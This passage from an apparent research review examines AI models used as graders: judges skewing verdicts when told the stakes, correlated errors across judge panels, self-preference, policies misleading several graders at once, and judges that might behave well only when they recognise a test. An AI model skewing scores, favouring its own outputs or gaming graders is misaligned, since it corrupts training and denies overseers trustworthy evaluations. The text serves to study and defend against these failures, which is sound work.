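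These scenarios tell the judge what will happen to the other agent and how the two have interacted before. A rubric grader normally sees a prompt, an answer and some criteria, so it has much less information that could motivate it to skew a score. A capable grader could still infer that low scores will change the model it is grading. The experiments show that some models will skew a verdict when the stakes are obvious, but none placed the judge inside a training run, so they don't show that any grader has done this during training.

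### Several judges with the same faults

A developer that doesn't trust one judge can ask several. This helps a great deal if their errors are independent, but they usually aren't.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By the same formula that Shen and colleagues used for overlapping criteria, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those 319 (90.9%). If they had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent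 judges on an ordinary preference benchmark.

More accurate judges still make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs that tested safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

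A correlation of this size removes most of the benefit of a second opinion on rare cases. Suppose that two judges each miss 0.1% of dangerous answers, the most that the clean audit allows. The chance that both miss the same one is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, they would both miss one dangerous answer in a million. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss about 560. Nobody has measured the correlation for errors this rare, so the second figure is only an illustration.

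Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers did. But in Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Policies can exploit such shared faults. In Zhou's study, for example, wrong maths answers misled graders from three companies at once.

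### What developers can still check

Developers can detect a judge's common biases statistically by showing it the same answer with and without a stated consequence, or by comparing its errors on its own answers with its errors on other models' answers. About 330 answers in each condition would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as DeepSeek-R1's, from 33% to 23%. But a test of that size would not reveal a judge that misbehaved once in 10,000 cases, and a judge that recognised the test could behave well throughout.

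Developers have started to run such tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one that tells a model that Claude wrote the transcript it is about to rate. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, this raised the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only bias caused by naming the author. In both *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and Khullar and colleagues' experiments, naming the author created little bias, yet judges still favoured their own work, so a model could pass the test and still prefer answers that resemble its own.

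Comparing graders from different developers can expose a bias that only one of them has. For example, a judge that favours its own family should stand out against judges from other families. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel of five models showed less self-preference than its members, but still showed some. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with GPT-5 as a grader of political even-handedness. The two disagreed on some pairs of answers, apparently because Claude put more weight on whether both sides got equal substance and presentation. Such disagreements show which pairs to check, but a person still has to decide which grader was right.

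Hossain and colleagues recommend addressing faults that leading models share by measuring the judges' errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. They also found that adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead scores a model by how much its answer helps predict other models' answers. The paper reports that this method resists deception even when the supervisor is weak. The method seems less likely to help if most of the models share a false belief, because each model's answer would then help predict the others.

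Narrow criteria leave a judge less room for discretion. Self-preference was much milder when judges used rubrics than when they chose between two answers. Among HealthBench's criteria, it was comparatively low for those about following instructions, and higher for those about communication and emergency referrals and those that describe faults. But precise criteria don't prevent self-preference on their own. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was largest when it judged whether a program passes a particular test, which is about as narrow as a question can be. Judges were also slightly more biased when they saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list.

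The best safeguard is that people can examine the trained model directly, whatever the grader's aims were. If a grader had regularly rewarded bad research plans, the experts would have noticed, and they did notice the needless complexity that Goel and colleagues' grader had missed. This works less well for faults that are rare or that reviewers lack the expertise to spot, because auditing answers has the same limits as auditing verdicts. It also takes time: a developer can test a trained model for weeks before release, but an agent's action that a judge approves may take effect before anyone has checked the verdict.
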